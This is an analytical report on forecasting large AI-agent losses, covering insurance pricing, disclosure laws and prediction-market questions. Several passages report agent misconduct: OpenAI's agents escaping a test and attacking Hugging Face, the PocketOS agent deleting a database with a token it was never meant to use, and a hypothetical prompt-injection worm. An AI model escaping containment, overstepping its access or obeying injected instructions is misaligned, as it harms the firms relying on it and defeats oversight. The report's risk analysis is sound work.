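Suppose p is 2%, v is 0.8, ρ is 10%, the deductible is $50,000 and the limit is $5 million. The numbers in the first two columns of the table are also assumptions.

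| Size of loss | Chance, given a failure | Payment after deductible and limit | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| $300,000 | 9% | $250,000 | $22,500 |
| $12 million | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 |

The average payment is $72,500, so L = 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $72,500 = $1,044. The expected total loss is $3,480, more than three times as much. The deductible, the limit and the two discounts account for the difference.

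The premium is higher than L because the insurer has to survive bad years and cover its costs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent edits a program and then makes a bulk change to a production database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, and the database change creates nearly all the risk. The rules give a 22.1% chance of failure and an expected loss of $6,453 on an assumed stake of $29,200. The premium is

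1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

where $18,327 is the tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The 22.1% comes from a choice of rule. It gives extra weight to the single worst action, whereas averaging the worst fifth of the actions, as the settings for the paper's simulations suggest, would give about 13%.

### What the tests show

Claim histories for agents do not yet exist, so the dollar figures in the paper's tests come from rules instead of from payments.

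The main pricing test simulated 25,000 episodes for four types of customer. A single price for everyone missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700, while a price based on the trace missed it by $569. The design favours the trace, because the simulation generated each trace from the episode's hidden failure probability with only a little noise. Real traces may reveal much less. On 5,000 real coding traces, the score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

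The simulated losses are also far too large to use as base rates. Each financial episode has a 15% chance of a claim averaging $501,000. At that rate, a firm would lose $10 million in about 133 episodes, and no sensible firm would keep using the agent that long.

Experts also reviewed the labels for 300 real coding traces. A second expert accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, but had seen the suggestions before judging, which makes agreement more likely. In the reviewed sheet, the reason for a loss is marked as fully justified in only 54% of cases and partly justified in the rest. According to the paper, the audit does not confirm the size of the losses.

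The researchers also tested whether the trace could help prevent losses. Using 1,000 real coding traces, they sent an episode for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. This policy reviewed 19% of episodes and reduced the tail loss by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule, which was to intervene in every dangerous type of action, affected 26% of episodes and left a tail loss of about $5,000. The agents' actions were real, but the researchers assigned the losses and assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent. The test is therefore better evidence that reviews can be targeted efficiently than that they would reduce actual losses by 72%.

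### When one model update hits every client

Insurers normally reduce their risk by adding clients, because one client's bad year is offset by other clients' good years. This fails if a faulty model update can hit every client at once. Let q be the chance of such an update in a year, μ₀ the average claim per client in a normal year, and μ₁ the average in a bad one. If individual claims have a standard deviation of σ in both kinds of year, the variance of the average claim across N clients is

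σ²/N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The left-hand term comes from differences between individual clients and shrinks as the number of clients, N, grows. The other term comes from the gap between normal and bad years. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proves that this term does not depend on N, so it remains however many clients the insurer has.

The table assumes that q is 1%, μ₀ is $1,000, μ₁ is $50,000 and σ is $20,000. It shows the standard deviation of the average claim, which is the square root of its variance.

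| Clients | Without shared failures | With shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $5,270 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $4,880 |
| 1,000,000 | $20 | $4,875 |

With 10,000 clients, the insurer would owe about $500 million in a bad year. If it had much less than that available, it would fail in about one year in a hundred. A forecaster who counts losses by root cause would see a 1% annual chance of a single $500 million event. Signing up more clients would not help, because it would make the event larger without changing how often it happens, as with the clusters of agents described earlier.

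The paper suggests lower coverage limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or government support for failures at model providers. If insurers exclude these failures, as Trout and colleagues recommend, their claim records will leave out some of the largest losses that a forecaster wants to count.

### A plan from the insurance industry

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues published a broader plan for insuring agents, including shared incident data, standards, audits and claims handling. Their premium formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts for the type of system, the sector and the risk of shared failures, and divides by one minus the profit margin. They would estimate probability by repeatedly testing a client's current system, and exposure by measuring the client's use of AI. They argue that past claims will go out of date too quickly, because the length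 of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

Test results are more current than claims data, but the Anthropic and AISI reviews showed that the rates tests measure depend heavily on test conditions. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price a new technology with little data. Insurers estimated one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000, and the insurers' estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude. This is encouraging, but it is one success chosen in hindsight, and reactors changed much more slowly than agents do.

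The authors have a clear commercial interest. The lead author and three others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells standards, audits and insurance for agents (Fortune, 2025). The paper's disclosure mentions three AIUC employees, although its author list shows four. The disclosure accompanies a comparison in which AIUC's standard is the only one that requires systems to reach set scores in performance tests. Other authors work for insurers and brokers, which also gain if companies think agents are risky enough to insure but safe enough to use. These interests are a reason for caution about claims such as AIUC's estimate that about $200 billion of US economic output depends on insurers' participation, though they don't make the pricing formula wrong. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* lists universities as the employers of all its authors.

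### Reading a probability from a premium

Dividing a premium by the possible loss usually overstates the probability of that loss. In the database example, dividing the $12,324 premium by the $29,200 possible loss gives 42%, almost twice the 22% used to set the price. The rest of the premium pays for administration and protection against bad years. Real premiums also include profit, and the share that goes to claims varies widely. According to Trout and colleagues, that share differed by 74 percentage points between the best and worst quarters of the group of the 20 largest US cyber insurers in 2020.

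A low policy limit hides the largest losses, which matter most for this forecast. Suppose the largest possible loss in the earlier example with a $5 million limit is $6 million instead of $12 million. The insurer still pays $5 million for that loss, so the expected claim is still $1,044, but the chance of a loss above $10 million falls from one in 5,000 to zero. Paid claims can also understate losses. Trout and colleagues report that when a company with cyber insurance has a breach, the insurance covers only 28% of the losses on average, so a $3 million claim may come from a $10 million loss.

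A policy that starts paying at $10 million would be more informative. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year to insure the part of any agent loss between $10 million and $20 million. All the inputs below are assumptions, and each row adds a correction to the one before.

| Correction | Implied chance of a loss above $10 million in a year |
|---|---|
| None: divide the premium by the $10 million limit | 1% |
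| Expenses, capital and profit take 60% of the premium | 0.4% |
| The average payment is $6.9 million, as a tail index of 1 implies | 0.58% |
| Half of such losses go unpaid because of exclusions or unproven causes | 1.2% |

The corrections nearly cancel out here, but only by chance. If expenses, capital and profit took 30% of the premium, the final figure would be 2%. That figure would apply only to a firm that the insurer had examined and accepted, and firms that insurers reject may well be riskier. A forecast for the whole economy would still need the number of firms at risk and the chance that they fail together.

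Changes in price may be easier to interpret than the price itself. If, for the same client and terms, an insurer doubles its price for cover above $10 million but doesn't change its price for cover below $1 million, it probably thinks large losses have become more likely. It may instead be paying more for the capital behind that cover, so a forecaster should check whether the price of cover for other rare disasters rose at the same time.

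## Disclosure rules: which ten-million-dollar losses become public

A forecaster usually learns of a loss only when somebody publishes it, while an insurer learns of it when a client makes a claim. None of the main US and EU disclosure laws requires a company to publish a loss just because an AI agent caused it or because it passed ten million dollars. The table lists the laws that come closest.

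| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies that report to the SEC | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | Yes |
| SEC quarterly and annual reports | The same companies | Material costs and risks | 40 or 45 days after a quarter, 60 to 90 after a year | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
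| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | An incident that affects critical services and either involves malicious access or passes two further thresholds, one of which is €100,000 in costs | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and 24 hours after it learns of it | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | A critical safety incident, such as a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No |
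| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents, with a similar $1 billion threshold for damage | 72 hours | No |

### The American securities rules

Item 1.05 has no dollar threshold. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2023), the SEC rejected proposals for one, such as a percentage of revenue, because some harms matter to investors but have no measurable cost. A company must instead judge, "without unreasonable delay", whether a reasonable investor would care about the incident. The four-day filing deadline runs from that judgement, not from the incident, so it puts no firm limit on the total delay. The US Attorney General can also postpone a filing for up to 120 days on national security grounds, and the SEC can allow more.

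An agent's mistake may not count as a cybersecurity incident. The definition in eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* requires an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or data. The accounting firm Forvis (2023) notes that the SEC treats accidents as unauthorized, so an agent accidentally wiping a database would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the definition covers an agent that has permission to pay invoices and pays the wrong people, because the systems keep working and the agent had the access it used.

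A company could also comply without giving a dollar figure or mentioning an agent, the details a forecaster most needs. It must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and material impact, but it can describe the impact in words and omit technical details that would interfere with its response.

Companies can voluntarily report less serious incidents under another heading, Item 8.01. In May 2024, SEC staff discouraged companies from using Item 1.05 for incidents that are not material, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025). The law firm Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident on Form 8-K since April 2024, 26 of them under Item 8.01. A forecaster who searched only Item 1.05 would have missed 63% of these companies.

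These rules may soon change. The SEC has had a petition to rescind Item 1.05 since 2025, according to its *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. Freewritings.law reports that the industry associations that want this would otherwise accept a narrower rule, limited to incidents that cause "actual harm" and to systems under the company's own control. A real ten-million-dollar loss would meet the first condition, but one that began at a model provider might not meet the second. National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* lists cybersecurity and litigation among the disclosures that the SEC may cut back.

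The SEC has also proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Cahill says the half-yearly report would be due the same 40 or 45 days after the period ends. A large company that first disclosed a 1 January loss in a periodic report could then wait until 9 August instead of 10 May. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects final rules on several pending proposals in early 2027.

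### The European and state laws

The AI Act's reporting duty probably has no practical effect before 2 December 2027, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the rules that define those systems and set out what their providers must do. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules start stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

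Most agents that write code or pay invoices will fall outside the high-risk categories. The duty to report also falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, not on the firm that used it and lost money. The law's list of serious incidents, reproduced by Springlex, includes serious damage to property, which may not cover lost profit. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), providers report to national authorities, or to the EU's AI Office if it alone supervises them.

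DORA, in force since January 2025, has a cost threshold of €100,000, roughly a hundredth of the ten million dollars used in this report. It counts costs before recoveries, including lost revenue. EU supervisors are therefore likely to hear of almost any agent failure that stops a bank's critical services and costs that much. But they publish only anonymous yearly totals, so outsiders could not identify individual cases.

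The two state laws are about catastrophes, and a $12 million loss is 1.2% of their damage threshold. SB 53 also covers some events that cause no financial loss, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. But the reports are confidential, and California will publish only an anonymized summary, starting in 2027.

### One $12 million error at three firms

Suppose that on Tuesday 10 November 2026 an agent deletes a payment system's production database, and the firm needs two days to restore it. Lost profit and extra spending come to $12 million. No attacker is involved, nobody is hurt and no data leaks.

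At a listed company with $50 billion in revenue, the loss equals about two hours of sales. Accountants often use 5% of pre-tax profit as a first test of materiality, which is $250 million if the company earns $5 billion before tax. The company would therefore almost certainly judge the loss immaterial, unless the failure had driven away an important customer or exposed a wider problem. It would then not have to file a Form 8-K, and its annual report, due by 1 March 2027, would include the cost in general expenses without listing it separately. The public would learn of the loss only through customers, employees, a lawsuit or a voluntary filing. If the company did judge the loss material, say on Monday 16 November, it would have to file by that Friday. A listed company with revenue of $100 million would very probably have to file, because the same error would cost it 12% of a year's sales.

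If the firm is a private start-up, the rules in the table probably don't apply. The loss could appear online the next day if the founder writes about it, as Jer Crane did after the PocketOS deletion. It could also surface a year later in a lawsuit or bankruptcy, since losing $12 million is enough to close many start-ups. It might also never become public.

An EU bank would have to report the outage quickly to its supervisor, but not to the public. The two-day outage passes DORA's thresholds for both downtime and cost. If the bank classified the incident as major at 3 p.m. on the Tuesday, it would have to send a first notice by 7 p.m., a fuller report within three more days and a final one, with the costs, about a month after that. Customers would notice that payments had stopped, but they would not know why or how much the outage cost. If the bank also had shares listed in the United States,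 it would have to disclose a material incident there on Form 6-K, as the financial industry association SIFMA (2026) notes, but a large bank would probably judge this one immaterial too. If the agent had sent wrong payments without interrupting any service, meeting the cost threshold alone would not have made the incident major.

### From an event to a disclosed event

Here d is the share of large losses that become public, with their size and the agent's role, before the forecast closes. This is narrower than in the discussion of registers, where d included every large loss that became public. If each loss becomes public independently of the others, the Poisson formula applies with λd in place of λ, the expected number of losses. If three losses are expected and d is 40%, both assumed values, the expected number of disclosed losses is 1.2. The chance of at least one loss is then 95%, but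 the chance of at least one disclosed loss is 70%. For the chance of a disclosed loss to reach 95%, the expected number of losses would have to be 7.5.

The disclosure probability d is an average over companies as different as the three firms, so it can be calculated from a separate estimate for each type. If 1.5 of the three expected losses fall on large listed companies, 0.5 on small listed ones and one on private firms, and the chances of timely disclosure are 30%, 90% and 30%, then the expected numbers of disclosed losses are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.3. These add up to 1.2 of the three losses, which is the 40% used above. Small listed companies have a sixth of all losses in this example but more than a third of the disclosed ones, so a forecaster who studied only public cases would overestimate their risk.

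A year without a public loss is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, 1.8 of the three expected losses stay hidden until after the deadline. Under the Poisson model, the number of hidden losses does not depend on the number of disclosed ones, so even if none has become public, the chance that at least one occurred is 83%. This assumes the forecaster is sure of the rate. A forecaster who is unsure should also lower the estimated rate after a year with no public losses.

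### Why recent months look quiet

Some losses are missing from the record only because they are new. The next table assumes that, in each quarter of a year, agents cause 20 losses above $1 million that will eventually become public. It also assumes what share of each quarter's losses is already public on 31 December.

| Quarter of the loss | Share public by 31 December | Count on 31 December | Corrected count |
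|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 95% | 19 | 20 |
| April–June | 80% | 16 | 20 |
| July–September | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| October–December | 20% | 4 | 20 |

The rate of losses stayed the same throughout the year, although someone who looked only at the third column would conclude that agents had become much safer. The counts can be corrected by dividing each one by the share of losses that should be public by now. This works well for the older quarters but poorly for the latest one, where a small difference in the count greatly changes the result. If two losses from the last quarter had become public instead of four, the corrected count would be 10, and if six had, it would be 30.

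The count of ten-million-dollar losses is usually zero, so the forecaster has to adjust the observation time rather than the count, as with under-reporting in the registers. The four shares average 61%, so a year of observation counts as about 0.61 years of complete records. If no large loss appears in that year, the Jeffreys estimate used earlier for Cyera's records rises from 0.5 to 0.82 losses a year.

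To estimate the shares, a forecaster needs the date of each loss and the date it became public. The estimate should use only older cases, because recent ones make the lag look too short. In December, for example, the only October losses already public are those that came out quickly. The lag can also change with the rules, and a move to half-yearly reports would make part of any older estimate out of date.

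### Separate dates for the loss and its disclosure

A forecast should therefore have two dates, one by which the loss must occur and a later one by which it must become public. If both are 31 December, a loss in November has only a few weeks to become public, and the forecast depends partly on how fast companies disclose losses.

The shares in the table show how much a later closing date helps. This example assumes that 65% of losses above ten million dollars eventually become public, with the same lags as the smaller ones. If the forecast closes on 31 December, the chance of timely disclosure, d, is 65% × 61%, or about 40%. Closing six months later would raise the share of eventual disclosures that arrive in time from 61% to 94%, if all those for losses in the first half of the year have arrived by then. That would raise d to about 61%. With three expected losses, the chance that at least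 one is disclosed in time would rise from 70% to 84%. Having no deadline would add only two more points, so six months is a reasonable compromise under these assumptions. The sample forecast for 2027 in the discussion of Amazon's outages allows the same six months, until 30 June 2028.

The forecaster should also publish both probabilities, here 95% that a loss occurs and 84% that one occurs and becomes public by the later date. Only the 84% forecast can be scored, but a company deciding how much access to give its agents needs to know how likely a loss is, whether or not it becomes public. If a 2027 loss became public in August 2028, it would be too late to change the forecast's result, but the forecaster should still include the loss in the base rate for the next forecast.

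## Prediction-market questions on agent losses in 2026

Manifold is a prediction market, a website where people bet on questions written by users. If a share that pays one unit for a "yes" trades at 0.25, traders as a group think the chance is about 25%. Three Manifold questions concern very large losses from AI in 2026, and each has written resolution criteria and a public probability. These probabilities should be interpreted with some caution, because the probability of a $1 billion loss is almost the same as that of a $100 million loss.

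Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* has a $100 million threshold. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* covers only companies worth over $10 billion. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* can also resolve yes on 100 deaths, and it has a separate probability for each closing year.

| Question | Harm required | Probability | Date | Traders | Total bets |
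|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Over $100 million | 25% | 9 May 2026 | 26 | about Ṁ3,000 |
| Major company | Over $1 billion, bankruptcy, or a halved market value | 21% | 19 April 2026 | 7 | Ṁ922 |
| Billion-dollar incident | $1 billion or 100 deaths | 25% by the end of 2026 | 30 October 2025 | 71 | Ṁ5,068 for all years |

Traders on Manifold bet play money called mana (Ṁ). A new user starts with Ṁ1,000, more than the total bet on the major-company question. All three probabilities predate the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, so traders may have changed their minds since.

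### What each wording lets in

| | Loss of control | Major company | Billion-dollar incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that a person approved and deployed | Not mentioned | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| Harm that a person intended | Excluded | Excluded | Counts if the AI did the planning |
| AI that works as designed | Excluded | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Fall in market value | Unclear | Counts if the value halves | Generally excluded |
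| Proof | Public documentation by 31 December 2026 | More likely than not, on evidence posted before the question closes | No rule |
| Borderline cases | No rule | Creator's discretion | May resolve as "N/A" |

The creator of the major-company question added the clause on human-approved code after a commenter asked about a bug introduced by Claude Code. Outages in November 2026 showed how much this clause can matter. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked outages at several large banks and the National Security Agency to botched patches. AI models had found security flaws faster than technical staff could safely repair them. One software executive told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the systems it will affect.

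Those outages would not count under the major-company question, whatever they cost, because people applied the patches. They would probably not count as a loss of control either, since a model that finds real flaws is working as designed. It is less clear whether they would count under the billion-dollar question. Its creator is reluctant to blame AI for code that a person has reviewed, but the criteria also cover harm that would not have happened without the AI, and that may include these outages. Forlini adds that nobody outside knows what the AI tools reported to the staff, or whether those reports overstated the danger.

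Ordinary agent errors are hard to classify under the loss-of-control question. The question's AI-written description defines loss of control to include any operation that the developers did not intend, but its notes exclude hallucinations and poor design from "true loss of control". If an agent misread an invoice and paid $120 million to the wrong supplier, traders could cite the definition to argue for "yes" or the notes to argue for "no".

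The description also lists "economic harm from market disruptions" as damage, and its background section cites a chatbot error that erased $100 billion in shareholder value. If such losses count, a one-day fall in share prices could resolve the question. Under the major-company question, a fall in market value counts only if it is at least 50%. But a company worth $12 billion could lose half its value after an error that directly cost it far less, so the question does not really set a minimum of $1 billion in direct losses.

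Both questions limited to 2026 close on 31 December and require the evidence by then, so they allow no extra time for losses late in the year to become public.

Giving the creator discretion helps with cases nobody foresaw, but traders then have to predict one person's judgement as well as the event. The creators of the major-company and billion-dollar questions have promised not to bet on them. If a year has only borderline events, the creator of the billion-dollar question may resolve that year as N/A, which cancels the bets. A commenter objected that this would take back profits traders had already made.

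### Three incidents under these criteria

The PocketOS deletion meets most of the criteria for cause, because the agent carried it out and nobody meant any harm. The loss is too small for all three questions, since even the high estimate given earlier was $2.75 million. PocketOS is also far too small for the major-company question. If the same deletion had caused a loss of more than $1 billion at a company worth $20 billion, all three questions should resolve to "yes".

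The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it and described an attacker using AI agents. Under that description, the attack would have counted as human misuse, which the loss-of-control question excludes. Within a week, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a test, which fits the definition of a loss of control very well.

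The major-company question also requires that "company insiders" activated the agent. OpenAI's staff activated it, not Hugging Face's, so OpenAI would have to be the company that suffered the damage, and nothing suggests that the attack cost OpenAI $1 billion.

Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, but it has not published what this cost. It found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Its chief executive requested $100 million of computing power from OpenAI. That amount happens to match the threshold of the loss-of-control question, but it is not a measure of the damage.

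Microsoft's outage of November 2026 was large enough to count, but it should not count under any of the three questions because AI agents do not appear to have caused it. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that the consultancy Anderson Economic Group put the loss at about $7 billion. On 13 November, Microsoft said that the problem had nothing to do with AI or agents and blamed a network upgrade, as NDTV Profit's *Recovery Is Underway* (2026) reports. A week later, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) gave a different root cause, a hidden Windows defect that made servers fail under heavy load. Microsoft sells AI agents and so has an interest in clearing them, but no public evidence contradicts its account.

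### Do the probabilities fit together?

If two questions used the same definition and differed only in their threshold, the tail rule from the bank records would connect their probabilities. We first convert each probability P into an expected number of events, λ = −ln(1 − P). A 25% chance corresponds to 0.288 events and a 21% chance to 0.236. Because the thresholds differ by a factor of ten, the implied tail index is

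α = log₁₀(0.288 ÷ 0.236) = 0.09

This would mean that 82% of losses above $100 million also exceed $1 billion. The estimates of α for bank and cyber losses ran from about 0.6 to 1.2. If α is 1, a 25% chance of a loss above $100 million implies only a 3% chance of one above $1 billion. Even an α of 0.5 implies a chance of just 9%.

The three weeks between the two prices don't explain the mismatch. The loss-of-control question was at 22% on Manifold on 19 April, the date of the 21% price, and using that price lowers the implied index to 0.02.

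Different definitions explain some of the gap. An agent following its instructions or a halved market value can lead to a "yes" on the major-company question but not on the loss-of-control question. Since neither question covers all the events the other does, the two probabilities do not strictly contradict each other. But the major-company question also excludes companies worth less than $10 billion. The extra ways to reach a "yes" would have to be very likely to raise the probability from 3% or 9% to 21%.

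Thin trading is probably the larger part of the explanation. Manifold showed six traders and Ṁ921 in bets on the major-company question at one point on 19 April and seven traders and Ṁ922 at another, so the seventh trader seems to have bet Ṁ1. A trader who thought the true chance was 3% could have bought 100 "no" shares for about Ṁ79 and expected a profit of Ṁ18. That may be too little to justify the time spent reading the criteria, though somebody would probably have made the trade with real money and more at stake.

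*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a post by a forecaster at the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, proposes 100 questions about AI on the real-money market Polymarket, with $1 million of liquidity behind each. More money alone would not fix badly worded questions, and the post warns that people can use forecasts as propaganda by writing leading questions or choosing forecasters who already agree with them.

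Small markets can give inconsistent probabilities even when their definitions match. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported market probabilities of 56% that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people and 55% that one would kill at least 1,000. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each question had fewer than 15 traders.

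As another check, we can use the billion-dollar question's cumulative probabilities to calculate the chance of a first qualifying event in each year, assuming that none has happened before.

| Year | By the end of the year, July 2025 prices | In that year alone (calculated) | By the end of the year, October 2025 prices | In that year alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 34% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
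| 2027 | 45% | 17% | 45% | 27% |
| 2028 | 53% | 15% | 54% | 16% |
| 2029 | 55% | 4% | 62% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 36% | 71% | 24% |

These calculations also use the probabilities for 2025, which were 15% in July and 8% in October. The July prices on Manifold implied that the risk would fall to 4% in 2029 and jump to 36% in 2030, which is hard to justify. Those prices had not moved since April, and traders had bet only about Ṁ100 since then. By October the pattern was smoother, though the peak in 2027 is still odd.

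A larger group using a single definition gave forecasts that imply a far more plausible α than 0.09. Metaculus is a site that combines its members' forecasts without betting. By January 2025, 135 people there had given a median of 75% on *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A version that required 1,000 deaths or $200 billion stood at 25% in December 2024, with 36 forecasters. These forecasts imply an α of 0.3 if the forecasters were thinking mainly of money, and 0.7 if they were thinking mainly of deaths, though 0.3 still suggests a very heavy tail.

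### From $100 million down to $10 million

None of the three Manifold questions covers a loss of $10 million. We can use the tail rule to estimate the expected number of such losses, by multiplying the expected number of events from the loss-of-control question by 10^α. The other two rows show the estimates if the traders' 25% is too high.

| Chance of a loss above $100 million | $10 million, α = 0.5 | $10 million, α = 0.7 | $10 million, α = 1 |
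|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Manifold, 9 May 2026) | 60% | 76% | 94% |
| 10% (assumed) | 28% | 41% | 65% |
| 5% (assumed) | 15% | 23% | 40% |

A heavier tail lowers the result here because we start from the large losses, and a heavier tail means fewer small losses for each large one. It raised the result earlier, when we started from small losses.

A forecaster who accepts the 25% can therefore put the chance of a $10 million loss anywhere from 60% to 94%, depending on the tail index α, which nobody has measured for agents. The loss is nearly certain only if α is at least slightly above 1. If α is 0.09, as the Manifold prices imply, the chance is only 30%.

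The calculation also treats the rate of losses as known. Suppose instead that there is a one in three chance that the rate is 1.39 losses a year above $100 million, and that otherwise losses of any size almost never happen. The chance of a loss above $100 million is still 25%. But even with an α of 1, the chance of a loss above $10 million is only about 33%, because lowering the threshold makes no difference if agents rarely cause losses at all.

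Traders do not seem to raise their probabilities much when the threshold is low. In Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, they gave a 38% probability to a serious incident caused by misaligned agent behaviour, although one serious injury or $100,000 in damage would have been enough. That is only 13 points above the 25% for a loss a thousand times as large. The year and wording were different, but traders seem to pay more attention to the kind of event than to the amount of money.

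Finally, the table covers only losses of control. A total estimate would also have to include losses caused by agents that worked as designed, for which there is no market price.

### A panel forecast for 2050

The most prominent expert forecast from 2026 covers much larger events over a much longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and the public, held between 19 May and 10 June. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

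The experts' 62% is about 4% a year if spread evenly over the period. Experts and superforecasters also estimated a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031, which gives roughly a 16% chance by then for the experts. The billion-dollar question on Manifold implied an 18% chance for 2026 alone. The two events differ, but the traders seem considerably more pessimistic about the near future, since Manifold's threshold of 100 deaths is harder to meet than the panel's 50.

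The panel's forecast can't be validly extrapolated to losses of $10 million. Starting from 4% a year, the calculation gives four such losses a year with an α of 0.5 and about 400 with an α of 1, so at least one would be nearly certain in either case. But it assumes that the 4% refers to losses of $100 billion, when much of it may come from accidents that kill 50 people. At the $10 million per death used in the billion-dollar question, 50 deaths equal $500 million, or 1/200 of $100 billion. The panel also expected many of these events to be cyberattacks, and some to involve people who deliberately use AI as a weapon. Its forecast is therefore of little use for estimating the chance that a company's agent deletes the wrong database.

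### A model question for ten million dollars

The criteria below expand the sample forecast given with the Amazon outages.

Will an AI agent cause a loss of at least $10 million in 2027? An agent is a language model or similar system that acts through software tools. The organisation running the agent must have given it credentials for the organisation's own live systems, data or money, or left them within its reach. Agents that break into another organisation's systems do not count. The agent itself must have executed the harmful change between 1 January and 31 December 2027, whether or not a person approved it. Advice that a person followed, and code that a person deployed, do not count. Nobody may have used or hijacked the agent to cause harm, and it must be probable that the loss would not have occurred without the agent's action. The loss must be at least $10 million in 2026 US dollars,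 counting the lost profit and extra spending of everyone affected by that one change, up to 90 days after it. Restored data and delayed sales reduce the loss, but insurance payments do not. Falls in market value do not count. By 30 June 2028, at least one of these sources must have published a figure for the loss: audited accounts or a regulator, a court, an insurer, the company itself, or an independent firm that explains its method. If they disagree, the source named earliest in this list decides. If the figure is a range, its central estimate counts, or the geometric mean of its ends if it has no central estimate. Three people named in advance, who may not bet, decide by majority and publish their reasons. The answer is "yes" if they find each condition more likely than not to be true, and otherwise "no".

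The second condition mentions credentials within the agent's reach because the agent in the PocketOS incident found a token nobody had meant it to use. That incident and the one on Grigorev's course platform would meet every condition except the one on size. The Hugging Face attack would fail the second condition, and the bank outages of November 2026 would fail the third.

I would ask about hijacked agents in a separate question, because the number of hijackings depends on how many attackers there are as well as on how reliable agents are. Some forecasters will want to count hijackings with other agent losses, since the victim loses just as much money.

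Manifold's question *Will AI impersonation on social media cause a minimum of $50M+* already names its accepted sources, which are company filings, press releases, earnings calls and four news organisations. It counts only losses that companies have actually suffered. But it adds up losses from many separate frauds, which the sixth condition above rules out.

An N/A rule would not help with losses that become public after the June 2028 deadline, because the judges cannot cancel a question over a loss they do not know about.

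The companion questions at $1 million and $100 million should differ from the $10 million question only in the amount. If traders then gave a 63% probability at $10 million, a tail index between 0.5 and 1 would imply a probability between 10% and 27% at $100 million. A market price of 50% at $100 million would imply an index of 0.16, and differences in wording could not explain such a low value.

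## Repeated predictions of an imminent disaster, and how to test a near-certain forecast

Most public warnings about AI agents lack the written criteria and probability that a prediction market requires. In 2025 and 2026, several commentators and firms predicted that an agent would soon cause a disaster, and one of them admits to making much the same prediction every six months. Even if such a prediction comes true, one outcome is poor evidence that the forecaster's confidence was justified. Testing a near-certain forecast requires either a very long track record or more information than whether the event happened.

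### Willison's "Challenger disaster"

On 8 January 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison forecast a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year, referring to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, 2026). He thought one was "due" because so many people, himself included, run agents "practically as root", with full control of the computer, and relax more each time nothing goes wrong. His worst case was a worm that spreads by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads and the agent follows them. The worm would add itself to the software packages that each victim can edit.

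The reasoning comes from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which Willison (2025) had summarised a month earlier in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what happens when organisations ignore safety rules, get away with it, and come to treat the unsafe habit as normal. Rehberger argues that companies do this when they let agents act on untrusted text, because they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. This plausibly explains why people take the risk and why the risk might grow, but it doesn't establish how often accidents will happen. Careless firms could go one year or ten without an accident, so the argument can't by itself support a one-year deadline.

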